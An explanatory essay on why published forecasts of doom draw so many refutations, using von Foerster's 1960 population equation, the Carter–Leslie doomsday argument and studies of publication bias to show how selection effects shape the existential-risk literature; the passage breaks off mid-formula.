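# Why published forecasts of doom are so often refuted, and how selection shapes the literature on existential risk

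## What does it mean for a forecast of doom to be refuted?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some of what physicists, demographers and philosophers publish about such risks amounts to a forecast of doom, which is a claim that extinction or a civilisation-wide catastrophe is likely, or likelier than most people believe. Other people then write that the forecast is wrong.

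Nearly every well-known forecast of doom seems to have drawn a published attempt to refute it. This may be because the forecasts are bad and competent readers keep finding the flaws, or because refutations are easy to publish, in which case good forecasts would attract them too. Both explanations could be true. A reader who finds a paper against a forecast and looks no further has in effect assumed that the forecasts are bad.

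To decide between these explanations, we need to consider selection effects, which are distortions that arise when something related to our question filters the cases we see. For example, a survey of only gym members will overestimate how much people in general exercise, even if every member answers truthfully.

### Three things called a refutation

People call a forecast "refuted" when someone has published a rebuttal, when someone has shown the argument to be unsound (it has a false premise, or its conclusion does not follow), or when the predicted event has failed to happen. One paper from 1960 has been refuted in all three senses, decades apart.

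In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. (Their equation is unrelated to the philosophical doomsday argument of Brandon Carter and John Leslie, which starts from our early place in the order of human births.) They fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population and found that growth was accelerating. The curve makes population roughly inversely proportional to the time left before a date in late 2026, so the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. On the date itself the formula divides by zero and the population is infinite. In 1960, with 66 years to go, a doubling took about 30 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the formula implied a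 doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

The rebuttals came quickly. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two batches of letters to *Science* in 1961 and a reply from the authors in 1962. Harold Dorn, also writing in *Science*, predicted that the paper would prove unreliable in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*. Dorn's forecast did badly. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the equation gave fairly accurate projections from the 1960s through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. In 1987 Umpleby published a paper in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The rebuttals therefore appeared some thirty years before the equation's projections began to fail.

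Critics also pointed out, without having to wait for data, that the last stretch of the curve is biologically impossible, because the number of humans cannot double in less than the nine months it takes for a baby to develop. But the doubling time drops below nine months only in the last year and a half before the date, and by then the curve has already put the population above 100 billion. The objection therefore rules out an infinite population but not the crowding that von Foerster and his co-authors had warned about when they wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". The forecast of crowding failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than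 half of what it was in 1960.

On 13 November 2026, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The prediction failed, but the uneventful day is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Cohen told Gibbs that the exact date was a joke (13 November was von Foerster's birthday) and that the calculation had an error of five and a half years either way, which extends the window into 2032. The curve's figure for 2020 is a better test. The Week reports it as more than 25 billion, about three times the actual population.

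It is also somewhat unclear what the paper was predicting. It said that population would approach infinity *if* growth continued as it had for two thousand years, but that pattern of growth ended. MacEachern does not think von Foerster and his co-authors believed in the date. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, goes further. He calls the paper tongue-in-cheek and says that von Foerster expected some "people-stat", a social or biological thermostat, to hold numbers down. Despite some tension, this reading is compatible with Cohen's complaint, because the equation has no term for human choice even though the discussion at the end of the paper is largely a plea for it.

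Many forecasts of doom set no date by which they could be proved false. Some people claimed that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would endanger the Earth. Physicists rebutted the claim, but it had no deadline that could pass and prove it false. Forecasts stated as probabilities are hard to refute for a different reason. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 10% chance this century and another gives it 1%. The first person then expects the century to pass without the catastrophe with 90% probability, and the second with 99%. That outcome is only 1.1 times as probable on the second view as on the first, so it would be weak evidence for the second view.

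That 1.1 is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It measures how far the evidence should change people's beliefs, from not at all at a ratio of 1 to enough to convince almost everybody at 100. We can also calculate this ratio for the discovery that a refutation exists, but that requires some idea of how papers come to exist.

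### How papers drop out of view

Publication bias is a selection effect in which a paper's conclusion affects its chance of being written, accepted or noticed. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, examined this bias in statistical studies. He counted fourteen steps from carrying out a study to its use in someone else's combined analysis, including the decision by the author's institution on whether to pay the page charges. Each step involves a human decision, which the study's result can influence. Studies that don't complete all the steps are said to be in the file drawer.

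Selective publication can mislead even when it is not very strict. Scargle imagined 1,000 studies of an effect that does not exist. By chance alone, 5% of them clear the usual threshold for statistical significance, and in his example only those 50 reach a journal. An analyst who combined them would calculate a probability of about 1 in 10^48 that chance would produce results so strong, although chance produced all 50.

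Publication can be nearly as selective in practice. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2008 analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 38 trials with positive results, researchers published 37 as positive. Of 24 with negative results, they published three as negative and another five as if they were positive. Anyone could count the unpublished trials because the regulator had a list of every registered trial, but nobody keeps a list of failed attempts to refute forecasts of doom.

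For writing on existential risk, Scargle's fourteen steps reduce to five stages: who studies the question, who writes about it, what journals accept, what readers notice, and what anyone can observe at all.

Selection begins before any paper is written. People who spend years studying extinction probably do not hold average views on how likely it is. They may also come from outside the field with the most expertise on the subject. Von Foerster, for example, was not a demographer, and according to The Week, demographers resented his paper as a provocation by outsiders.

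A researcher who finds a mistake in a forecast has something to write up, while one who spends a month looking for a mistake and finds none usually has nothing to submit. Researchers also have more reason to refute a forecast if it alarms people. According to a commentary in Project Syndicate, scientists had to spend valuable time and effort refuting the claims about black holes. Most of those physicists would presumably have ignored an equally bad argument about something harmless.

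*Science* printed letters about the 1960 paper in later issues because several had arrived. That policy is reasonable, but it brings objections into print faster than agreement, since readers seldom write to a journal to confirm that a paper's calculations are correct. Whether editors and referees generally prefer papers that contradict earlier ones is a separate question that requires evidence.

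Unlike most published papers, the 1960 paper attracted a lot of attention. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race", the *New York Times* ran a story, and the comic strip *Pogo* took up the subject. MacEachern thinks the theatrical parts, above all the fixed date, drew attention to the mathematics as well. It also helped that people could use the paper to support their own causes. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee as a reason to use more pesticides. Newspapers would hardly have written about the same curve in 2026 if the paper had had a sober title and given a window of eleven years instead of a fixed date.

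Unlike the others, the last filter works on the events themselves. Scargle retells a story about Diagoras of Melos, a Greek of the fifth century BC. Sailors who had survived shipwrecks hung portraits of themselves in a temple on Samothrace to thank the god of the sea, and someone showed Diagoras the portraits as proof that the gods intervene in human affairs. He asked, "where are they painted that are drowned?" Similarly, if a forecast of human extinction had come true, no one would be here to record its success. We would therefore find that every such forecast whose date has passed has failed, whether the risk had been tiny or large. This is an observation selection effect, which arises because some outcomes would leave no one to observe them.

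These filters may not all push in the same direction. Selection in who studies extinction might tilt the literature towards alarm, while selection in who writes replies tilts it back.

### Thirty readers of a sound argument

A small calculation shows how little the bare existence of a refutation can mean. The numbers are invented.

Suppose thirty people examine a sound argument, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly believing they have refuted it and publishing the result. If their errors are independent, the chance that none of them publishes a refutation is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 96%, even though the argument is sound.

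Now suppose that an unsound argument is certain to draw at least one refutation. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 0.96, or about 1.04. A reader with a 50% credence that the argument is unsound starts with odds of 1 to 1. Learning that a refutation exists multiplies those odds by 1.04, which raises the credence to about 51%.

The result depends heavily on how many people were looking:

| People who examine the argument | Chance that a sound argument draws a refutation | Likelihood ratio | 50% credence in unsoundness rises to |
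|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 91% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.7 | 79% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 61% |
| 30 | 96% | 1.04 | 51% |

The top rows overstate the strength of a refutation as evidence, because the calculation assumes that every reader of an unsound argument finds the flaw, and a lone reader could easily miss it. The calculation also assumes that readers make mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistake, a sound argument is less likely to draw a refutation than the table shows, and a refutation is somewhat stronger evidence. Still, it is clear enough that a refutation is weaker evidence when an argument has more readers. Forecasts become well known by having many readers, so anyone who asks whether famous forecasts of doom have refutations has already selected cases near the bottom of the table, where the answer is almost worthless as evidence.

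Nissen and colleagues built a formal model with the same logic. In one of their settings, a test supports a true claim 60% of the time and a false claim 20% of the time, and researchers publish every favourable result but only a tenth of the unfavourable ones. A reader unaware of this filter would give each favourable paper a likelihood ratio of 3, but the model's formulas give about 1.3 once the filter is taken into account. Over many papers the difference adds up, and a false claim that starts with a credence of 10% will probably end up accepted as fact. In their model the favoured results are those that support a claim, but the arithmetic is the same where writers and journals prefer refutations.

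All of this concerns only the fact that a refutation exists. Its content is separate evidence and can be far stronger. The objection about the nine months of pregnancy takes one sentence, anyone can check it, and it would be just as good if ten thousand people had been looking for objections. But if many capable people have tried to refute an argument and their best objection is weak, the argument looks stronger than before.

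Nobody seems to have measured whether forecasts of doom draw more refutations than other bold claims do. Measuring this would take a sample of forecasts chosen without regard to fame, a comparison set of equally bold claims about subjects that don't frighten people, and an estimate of how many people had examined each forecast and claim. That estimate would be the hardest to get, because most people who looked and found nothing wrong left no record.

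## Why has the doomsday argument drawn so many refutations?

The doomsday argument is a useful case because there is a rough count of the objections to it. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie set it out in print in 1989. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written a book on this kind of reasoning, says he has come across more than a hundred objections. He has argued at length that many of them fail, though he also thinks the argument itself fails.

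### The argument in numbers

In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom simplifies Leslie's version to a choice between two futures, one in which 200 billion humans will ever live and one in which 200 trillion will. About 60 billion humans have been born so far, so everyone alive today has a birth rank (a place in the order of all human births) of roughly 60 billion. The exact rank does not matter as long as it is below 200 billion.

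The unusual premise is the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who ever exist, in this case humans. If there will only ever be 200 billion humans, a random one is certain to be among the first 200 billion. If there will be 200 trillion, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Your early birth rank is therefore 1,000 times more probable if the future is short (a likelihood ratio of 1,000).

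You update beliefs on evidence with Bayes' theorem, by multiplying your odds by the likelihood ratio. Bostrom supposes that you gave the short future a 5% credence before you thought about birth ranks, so your odds were 5 to 95. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives odds of 5,000 to 95, or a credence of about 98%.

Suppose one urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million, and you draw ball number 7 from an urn chosen by a coin toss. You should be 99.999% sure that you drew from the urn with ten balls. Nobody objects to this calculation for urns, but people disagree about whether being born is enough like drawing a ball for the doomsday argument to use it.

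The result also depends on your initial credence in the short future. Olum (2000) points out in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that the short future becomes almost certain unless that credence was around 1 in 1,000 or lower. The argument raises a credence of exactly 1 in 1,000 to about 50%, and a credence of one in a million to only 0.1%. It therefore determines how far a credence should move, but the initial credence has to come from ordinary evidence about nuclear war, asteroids and so on. Leslie himself stressed that the argument does not show that doom will strike soon.

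Even the short future could last for centuries. Elsewhere in the chapter, Bostrom imagines a stable population of 12 billion people who each live for 80 years, which means 150 million births a year. At that rate, the remaining 140 billion births would take more than 900 years, and they could take far longer if the population shrank. The argument is also compatible with our descendants changing so much that they no longer count as the same kind of observer.

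The result also depends on considering only two futures. In his blog post *Reasoning about doom* (2024), Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who teaches the argument, tries a prior on which every total from 1 to 10^100 humans is equally likely. After the update, a total of exactly 100 billion is 1,000 times as probable as a total of exactly 100 trillion. But there are so many more large totals than small ones that his formula gives only about a 1.5% chance that the total stays below a trillion. Nobody would seriously adopt that prior, but it shows how much of the 98% comes from ignoring every other possibility.

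Schwarz doesn't think this resolves the puzzle. He imagines a device that will destroy humanity if some unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and guarantee its survival for millions of years if the digit is odd. Here there really are only two possible futures, and each starts at 50%. By the same reasoning, we should then be almost certain that the digit is even, merely because we were born early.

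### A hundred objections and thirteen supporters

Bostrom gives his estimate at the start of *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the next chapter of the book. The chapter covers published objections and ones people raised with him personally, and he says many of them are inconsistent with each other. Merging those that share a basic idea would still leave dozens. He says objectors often seem extremely confident, at least until a defender of the argument gets to reply. He wonders whether people find the conclusion so counterintuitive, or so threatening, that they accept every criticism of it as valid.

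This is one person's recollection, and an objection raised after a lecture may be worse than anything a referee would let through. However, a footnote in the chapter lists some of the published objections, naming 18 works from 1992 to 2000. It also lists four replies, three by Leslie and one by the astrophysicist Richard Gott.

In print, then, the argument seemed to have almost no supporters. Yet Bostrom also lists thirteen "distinguished supporters", whose names he got from Leslie in a personal communication: five philosophers, including J.J.C. Smart and Antony Flew; seven physicists, including Carter, Gott and Paul Davies; and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye. Bostrom's history of the argument credits only three of the thirteen (Leslie, Gott and the physicist Holger Nielsen) with publishing a version of it.

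The doomsday argument may have drawn so many refutations because philosophers who agree with an argument seldom have anything to publish about it, whatever the journals prefer. The same is true of researchers who find no mistake in a forecast. So a count of papers probably understates how many people accept the doomsday argument.

The list is weak evidence, though. It came from the argument's most committed advocate, it includes people for their eminence, and nobody compiled a matching list of eminent people who privately rejected the argument. Two of the thirteen, Delahaye and the physicist Frank Tipler, also appear in Bostrom's footnote of published objections, so they may have supported only some version of the argument, or supported it only for a time. Bostrom reports that most people who hear the argument at first think something must be wrong with it, and that only a small minority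 find it obviously right. If that is correct, private opinion is also mostly against the argument, but less so than the published record.

An opponent's testimony is somewhat better evidence. The philosopher Mark Greenberg, reviewing Leslie's book for the London Review of Books in 1999, conceded that people's objections to the argument "tend not to hold up under scrutiny" and that some sceptics come to accept it. He had no reason to exaggerate, since he then offered his own refutation.

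Bibliographies can filter the debate further. The Anthropic Preprint Archive's *The Doomsday Argument* is Bostrom's annotated list of nineteen papers. At least eight criticise some version of the argument, and Bostrom wrote or co-wrote most of the replies. Leslie had written a monograph and more than a dozen papers on the subject, but none is on the list, presumably because it includes only papers that are free to read online. Someone who learned about the debate there would find the argument defended mostly by Bostrom, who rejects its conclusion.

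Some of the hundred objections also target different versions of the argument. Gott argued in *Nature* in 1993 that if there is nothing special about the moment when you observe something, there is a 95% chance that it will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its current age. For a species that is 200,000 years old, that means another 5,100 to 7.8 million years. The method leaves out everything else we know. Bostrom, who rejects it, points out that a terrorist whose explosives are already on the truck should not use it to predict how much longer Stonehenge will stand. This objection does not apply to Leslie's version, which starts from a prior based on all the other evidence. In *What, Precisely, is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* (2018), McCutcheon blames half-truths in the popular versions with balls and urns for provoking many of the critics. He thinks Carter's own argument does not depend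 on them.

### 499 wrong and 501 right

In 1998 Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver published "A Refutation of the Doomsday Argument" in *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal. They proposed that a good method of inference should be a better guide to the truth than flipping a coin, and claimed that the doomsday argument does not meet this standard.

Korb and Oliver's test case is a population that dies out after exactly 1,000 people. Each person applies the argument and concludes that the total will be at most twice their own birth rank. Person 400, for example, infers a total of at most 800 and is wrong. Everyone from person 500 onwards is right, which makes 501 correct inferences and 499 wrong ones, a result Korb and Oliver called "a lousy track record".

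Bostrom replied in the same journal with *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* (1999). He noted that 501 out of 1,000 is slightly better than a coin toss, but his main point was that people who reason this way give only about even odds that the total is at most twice their rank, so it would be strange if many more than half of them were right. The method does much better on claims it supports more strongly. If everyone infers that the total is at most three times their rank, 667 of the 1,000 are right, and if they infer that it is at most thirty times their rank, 967 are right.

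Korb and Oliver answered that the tiny advantage over a coin shrinks toward zero as the imagined population grows. This is true, since with a million people the count would be 500,001 to 499,999, but the success rate for the threefold claim would still be about two thirds. They also said that even if believers in the argument can protect themselves by declining the worse bets, their principles are still bad guidance. Bostrom responded that people who followed those principles in this example could expect to gain money. I think he clearly wins this exchange, because a claim made with 50% confidence should fail about half the time.

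Another of the paper's objections was that the argument, applied to the minutes since you first heard of it, implies that you will die before you finish reading. Bostrom replied that healthy people start with an extremely low probability of dying within half an hour, and that even a large increase would leave it low. He also doubted that the argument applies to a single life, since we know roughly how long other people live.

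In 1997 Peter Landsberg and Jeff Dewynne also tried to use the argument against itself, by applying it to how long people will believe it. The same reply works, because we have ordinary evidence about how long such beliefs last, and that evidence belongs in the prior.

Korb and Oliver also claimed that a sample of one person is too small to shift anyone's beliefs much unless we artificially limit the hypotheses. But in the urn example, drawing a single ball is enough to shift beliefs a lot. In their own example with 2,048 hypotheses, Bostrom calculates that the argument still cuts the expected human population by more than 43%.

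Finally, they objected that nobody is a random member of the species, because our genes could not have come before those of our ancestors. Bostrom answered with Leslie's example of someone who plans to raise three humans of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex in another. If you learn that you are one of these people and you are female, you should conclude that the larger group is almost certainly female, even though your genes would have made you female either way.

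These replies are good, but they don't show that the argument is sound. Bostrom concluded only that people needed to keep looking for what, if anything, was wrong with it. The dispute produced at least three publications, since Korb and Oliver published a comment on his reply. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* (2002), an annotated bibliography for physicists, lists all three.

### The objection that people keep rediscovering

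The most durable objection is that, although your early birth rank favours a short future, your existence favours a long one. If 200 trillion people will ever live rather than 200 billion, there are 1,000 times as many people you could be. Under the self-indication assumption, you should therefore weight hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply, before considering your birth rank.

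In Bostrom's example, the initial odds of a short future are 5 to 95. Taking your existence into account changes them to 5 to 95,000. Your birth rank then multiplies them by 1,000, which gives 5,000 to 95,000, the same as the initial odds. The two adjustments cancel exactly for any two population sizes, because the factor for existing is proportional to the total population and the factor for having a particular rank is inversely proportional to it.

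The Dutch philosopher Dennis Dieks proposed something like this in 1992. Kopf, Krtouš and Page proved in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994) that the cancellation is exact, and found only after working out their objection that Leslie had already discussed it and was unconvinced. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have reached it independently in 1999, Olum defended it a year later, and Bostrom says that several other people have put versions of it to him. He also finds it in papers that don't use the name, including one by Dieks, who he thinks would vigorously deny it. So several of the hundred objections are the same one.

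Olum explains the disagreement with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom reason that the probability of heads was 1/2 before you saw your room number and is 99% afterwards. Olum reasons that the probability of tails was 99% before you saw the number, because far more people would exist to ask the question, and that seeing it lowers the probability to 1/2.

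Each calculation is right for a different experiment. If a scientist picks her subjects at random from a large pool, being picked is evidence that she needed many, and Olum's answer is correct. If she promised you a place however the coin landed, being picked is no evidence of how many she needed, and the other answer is correct. Olum says coming into existence is more like the random pick, because a guarantee could apply to at most ten people, and everyone else created after tails would have to reason differently. Leslie objected that we were never souls waiting for bodies, with a better chance of getting one the more bodies there were.

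Bostrom's main reply is the case of the presumptuous philosopher. In it, physicists have narrowed their search for a final theory to two candidates that seem equally good. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. Before the physicists can run a simple experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher announces that it is unnecessary because the second theory is a trillion times more likely to be true. The self-indication assumption seems to support the philosopher. Birth ranks cannot cancel the effect here, because nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the universe. Worse, the assumption would make us certain that the universe is infinite if we initially gave that any chance of being true.

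Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a 2024 paper in the journal *Synthese*, goes further and argues that rejecting the self-indication assumption leads to something worse. In one case, a machine will guarantee an enormous future population unless the next hundred hands in a poker game are all royal flushes. Anyone who accepts the doomsday argument should then expect a hundred royal flushes, if the population is large enough. In another case, which comes from Bostrom, Adam and Eve know that having a child would lead to billions of descendants. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer passes their cave, and by the same reasoning Adam can then expect the deer to appear.

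*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* also notes that the self-sampling assumption leads to its own version of the presumptuous philosopher. This philosopher would reject strong archaeological evidence that quadrillions of people like us had lived in prehistory, because it would make our late birth too unlikely. The physicists should still run their experiment, since nobody should be completely certain of the self-indication assumption.

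I find the poker case harder to accept than the physics case. In the physics case, the philosopher infers how the world already is from the fact that he exists, and people often infer past or present facts from evidence. In the poker case, someone predicts the cards from what would happen after the game. Not everyone shares this reaction, and it doesn't prove that the self-indication assumption is true.

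### What the number of refutations can tell us

Many of the refutations contradict one another. Greenberg mainly objects that nobody picked us at random from all the humans who will ever live, so our birth ranks are no evidence about the future. If he is right, the self-indication assumption has nothing to cancel (although he offers something close to that assumption as a fallback). Kopf and his co-authors accept that our birth ranks are random, and their calculation depends on it.

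Suppose there are forty explanations of what is wrong with the argument, each with a 2% chance of being right. If no two of them can both be right, there is an 80% chance that one of them is. We should then expect any particular refutation to fail, but still expect the argument to be unsound. A forty-first explanation would not necessarily raise the total to 82%. Unless it contained an idea we hadn't allowed for, most of its probability would come from the other forty.

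So the number of refutations adds very little to the case against the argument, though a single sound one is enough to defeat it. Bostrom, for example, defended the argument against Korb, Oliver and Greenberg, but still wrote that it "ultimately fails". His objection concerns the reference class, the group from which you should consider yourself a random sample. You get a different answer if you use all humans than if you use only those who know who discovered the structure of DNA, even if you are convinced that both groups will die out at the same time. He argues that the choice of group is partly subjective, which leaves the argument inconclusive.

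Perhaps, then, the argument draws so many refutations because it is wrong and its mistake is hard to find. Zeno's paradoxes had a similar history. Philosophers have long disagreed about the flaw in his proof that Achilles can't overtake the tortoise, but their disagreement was never a reason to believe the proof, because everyone can see that Achilles does overtake the tortoise.

A sound argument with an unwelcome conclusion would also attract many confident and conflicting refutations. The doomsday argument takes a paragraph to state, uses one theorem and requires no equipment, so it has had far more than thirty readers. In the earlier calculation, thirty were enough to make the mere existence of a refutation nearly worthless as evidence. We also can't check the conclusion by observation, such as by watching a race, because it is about how confident we should be. Even if every past use of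 the argument had failed, that would prove little, since some people have to be born early.

Some other evidence does suggest that the argument is wrong. Several people arrived at the self-indication assumption independently, which is more likely if they found a real flaw than if each made a separate mistake, although many people can make the same mistake. Some philosophers who know the debate well reject the argument even though they also reject most of the standard objections to it. The poker and deer cases are stronger evidence than either, because anyone can examine them without knowing how many people have objected.

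In response to such cases, defenders such as Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, point out that any method of learning from data will mislead a few people with unusual data. For example, someone from Monaco who knew nothing else about the world's populations might conclude that Monaco probably has more people than the United States. Bostrom made the same point about a Cro-Magnon who used the doomsday argument. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies that the problem is Adam's obviously unjustified confidence about the deer, not that he would turn out to be wrong.

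Philosophers still haven't agreed on what mistake, if any, the doomsday argument contains. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, writes of a "crucial flaw" in the original argument and builds a version that he says avoids it, starting from how unlikely it is that we are among the most important people who will ever exist. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, argues that doomsday-style reasoning leads to solipsism, the belief that you are the only conscious being, because it always favours worlds with fewer observers. *Against Self-Location* (2024) questions whether there is any rationally compelling way to assign probabilities to which observer you are. If there is none, that would undercut the self-sampling assumption without supporting the self-indication assumption as a replacement.

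The argument still has defenders. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) is subtitled "Reviving the Doomsday Argument". In October 2026, Brewer and colleagues kept the central step, in which the evidence counts against a hypothesis in proportion to the number of humans it predicts. They reject the way the self-indication assumption inflates the population of the universe, because it leads to the presumptuous philosopher problem. They call the effect of birth rank modest, and it may be when other evidence about the future is strong, but the same effect favors a total of 200 billion people over 200 trillion by a factor of 1,000.

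## Do journals favour papers that contradict earlier ones?

Supporters of the doomsday argument have published far less about it than its critics have. They may have had nothing new to add, but journals might also have rejected their papers. A paper that only confirms an existing argument is hard to get published because, unlike a refutation, it gives readers nothing new beyond a little more confidence in that argument.

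There is some evidence that journals favour papers that contradict earlier work over papers that agree with it. But where researchers have measured this preference, it is modest, and smaller than the preference for positive findings.

Part of the pressure comes from how universities use journals. In *Against Publishing Without Belief*, the philosopher Basu argues that readers now rely on journals to pick out what is worth reading, while universities rely on them to decide whom to hire and promote. The second use undermines the first because it gives authors a reason to make their work look newer than it is. Basu cites a count of abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, in which the use of positive words such as "novel" and "innovative" rose by 880% between 1974 and 2015. The researchers who made the count suspected exaggeration, although Basu notes that standards for what counts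 as novel may have fallen instead.

Journals that favour novelty do not necessarily favour papers that contradict earlier ones, however, because a new forecast of doom is at least as novel as a refutation of an old one.

### Extreme results that arrive early

In *Early extreme contradictory estimates in published research*, Ioannidis and Trikalinos looked for signs that investigators and editors in medical research favour contradictory findings. They reasoned that if controversial data are attractive, the most extreme results on both sides of a question should appear early, as long as researchers can produce data quickly. One group reports a strong effect, and another soon gets attention by reporting the opposite. Ioannidis and Trikalinos called this the Proteus phenomenon, after the Greek sea god who changed shape.

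They took 44 meta-analyses (analyses that combine all the studies of one question) on whether a genetic variant is associated with a disease. These covered 534 studies, which researchers can usually finish quickly because they use existing cases. For comparison, they also took 37 meta-analyses of randomised trials of medical treatments, covering 384 trials, which usually take longer. They then repeated each meta-analysis year by year, as if the results were just coming in, and recorded how much the studies disagreed at each point.

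Disagreement between studies peaked within the first two assessments in 31 of the 40 genetic meta-analyses where it was measurable. Among the trials, it did so in 15 of 32. The journal version, *Early extreme contradictory estimates may appear in published research* (2005), also gives the order in which the extremes appeared. The most favourable result ever reported had appeared by the first assessment in 22 of the genetic meta-analyses, and the least favourable in only 10. The pattern reversed at the second assessment, when the least favourable appeared in 15 and the most favourable in 5. The trials showed no such sequence.

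We should expect some of that reversal even if nobody cared about contradiction. The most favourable result had already appeared in 22 of the 44 meta-analyses, which left only 22 in which it could still appear, compared with 34 for the least favourable result. That would produce more unfavourable than favourable extremes in the second round, though probably not three times as many. Ioannidis and Trikalinos also allow that large genuine differences between studies could produce opposing results in quick succession. A preference for contradictory results would produce the same pattern, but the pattern doesn't show who had that preference, or that editors had it at all.

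The contrast between genetic studies and trials is still useful, because it suggests that contradictions appear fastest where they take little work to produce. Objecting to a philosophical argument takes even less work than a genetic study, and the letters to *Science* about von Foerster's equation came within months. If forecasts of doom follow the same pattern, the first forecast and the first rebuttal will both tend to be more extreme than what people write later.

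### What political scientists would publish

A more direct method is to ask researchers what they would do with a paper, as Berinsky, Druckman and Yamamoto (2020) did with political scientists in *Publication Biases in Replication Studies*. They distinguished three biases. File-drawer bias favours statistically significant results over non-significant ones. Repeat-study bias works against replications, which retest an earlier finding with new data. Gotcha bias favours replications that contradict the original study over those that agree with it.

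*Supporting Information for: Publication Biases in Replication Studies* (2020) reports that emails reached 5,105 faculty members at American universities that grant PhDs, and that 993 of them judged at least one vignette, a short description of an imaginary paper. They said whether they would submit the paper as its author, recommend it as a reviewer or support it as an editor. The imaginary papers differed in sample size, how surprising the result was and whether the study was a replication, among other things.

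Berinsky and colleagues found all three biases, but the two that concern replications were notably smaller than the file-drawer bias. The size of the gotcha bias depended on the study. Some of the estimates are below, in percentage points of respondents who would act in favour of publication:

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Extremely exciting or important hypothesis, against not at all | 20.7 |
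| Sample of 5,000, against 50 | 17.8 |
| Extremely surprising result, against not at all | 13.4 |
| Gotcha bias, non-significant replication with a sample of 5,000 | 15.3 |
| Gotcha bias, non-significant replication with a sample of 50 | 4.9 |
| Gotcha bias, significant replication with an unsurprising result | 5.2 |
| Gotcha bias, significant replication with an extremely surprising result | about 0 |

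The preference for contradictions was therefore strongest when they were most convincing. A study of 5,000 people that finds no effect is good evidence against the effect, but a study of 50 may simply have been too small to detect it. Reassuringly, this suggests that respondents wanted contradictions partly because they were informative. The biases were also about the same whether people answered as authors, reviewers or editors, so authors seem to do much of the filtering before papers reach an editor.

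Despite gotcha bias, a replication that finds no effect where the original study found one would usually be harder to publish than a replication that also finds the effect. Contradicting the original helps its chances, but file-drawer bias hurts them because its result is not significant. Berinsky and colleagues' model implies that the harm outweighs the help whenever file-drawer bias is the larger of the two biases, which it was on average.

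Journals' preference for positive results probably matters more for empirical forecasts of catastrophe than for philosophical ones. A study that looks for a danger and doesn't find it resembles a non-significant result. *Footprint of Publication Selection Bias on Meta-Analyses* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much this preference distorts more than 68,000 meta-analyses. Correcting for it lowered the median probability that an effect exists from 99.8% to 70.7% in environmental science, and from 99.9% to 29.7% in economics. When the effect is a harm, the preference favours papers that report danger. In philosophy, showing that an argument is invalid is a positive finding, so a refutation would benefit from contradicting earlier work without being penalised for finding nothing.

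A gotcha bias of 15 percentage points would not mislead readers much. Suppose that people who check papers find fault with 60% of the unsound ones and 20% of the sound ones. If journals published every check, a reported fault would be three times as likely for an unsound paper as for a sound one, a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose journals publish half of the checks that find a fault and 35% of those that don't. Then 68% of the published checks of unsound papers would find a fault, compared with 26% for sound papers, so the ratio would fall only to 2.6. A much stricter filter, like the one in Nissen and colleagues' model, would be needed to bring it close to 1.

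About a fifth of the people emailed replied, and their answers were about imaginary papers. Real editors may behave differently. The answers also come from a field where a successful replication is at least a recognised kind of paper.

### Why a useful journal has to be selective

The economists Frankel and Kasy (2022) argue in *Which Findings Should Be Published?* that ignoring a paper's findings when deciding whether to publish it would have its own drawback. They assume that papers are valuable because they help people make decisions, and that each publication takes up space or attention that another paper could have had.

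Suppose a town has to choose the height of a sea wall. Its best guess is 5 metres (the prior mean), with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A researcher then estimates the right height with a standard error of 1 metre. The estimate and the prior are equally precise, so the town's new best guess would be halfway between 5 metres and the estimate. If publishing the study is worthwhile only when it changes the planned height by at least half a metre, the journal should publish estimates of at most 4 metres or at least 6 and reject the rest. An estimate of 5.3 metres, for example, would raise the wall by only 15 centimetres.

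In general, if the harm from a wrong decision grows with the square of the error, Frankel and Kasy show that a journal should publish an estimate X when

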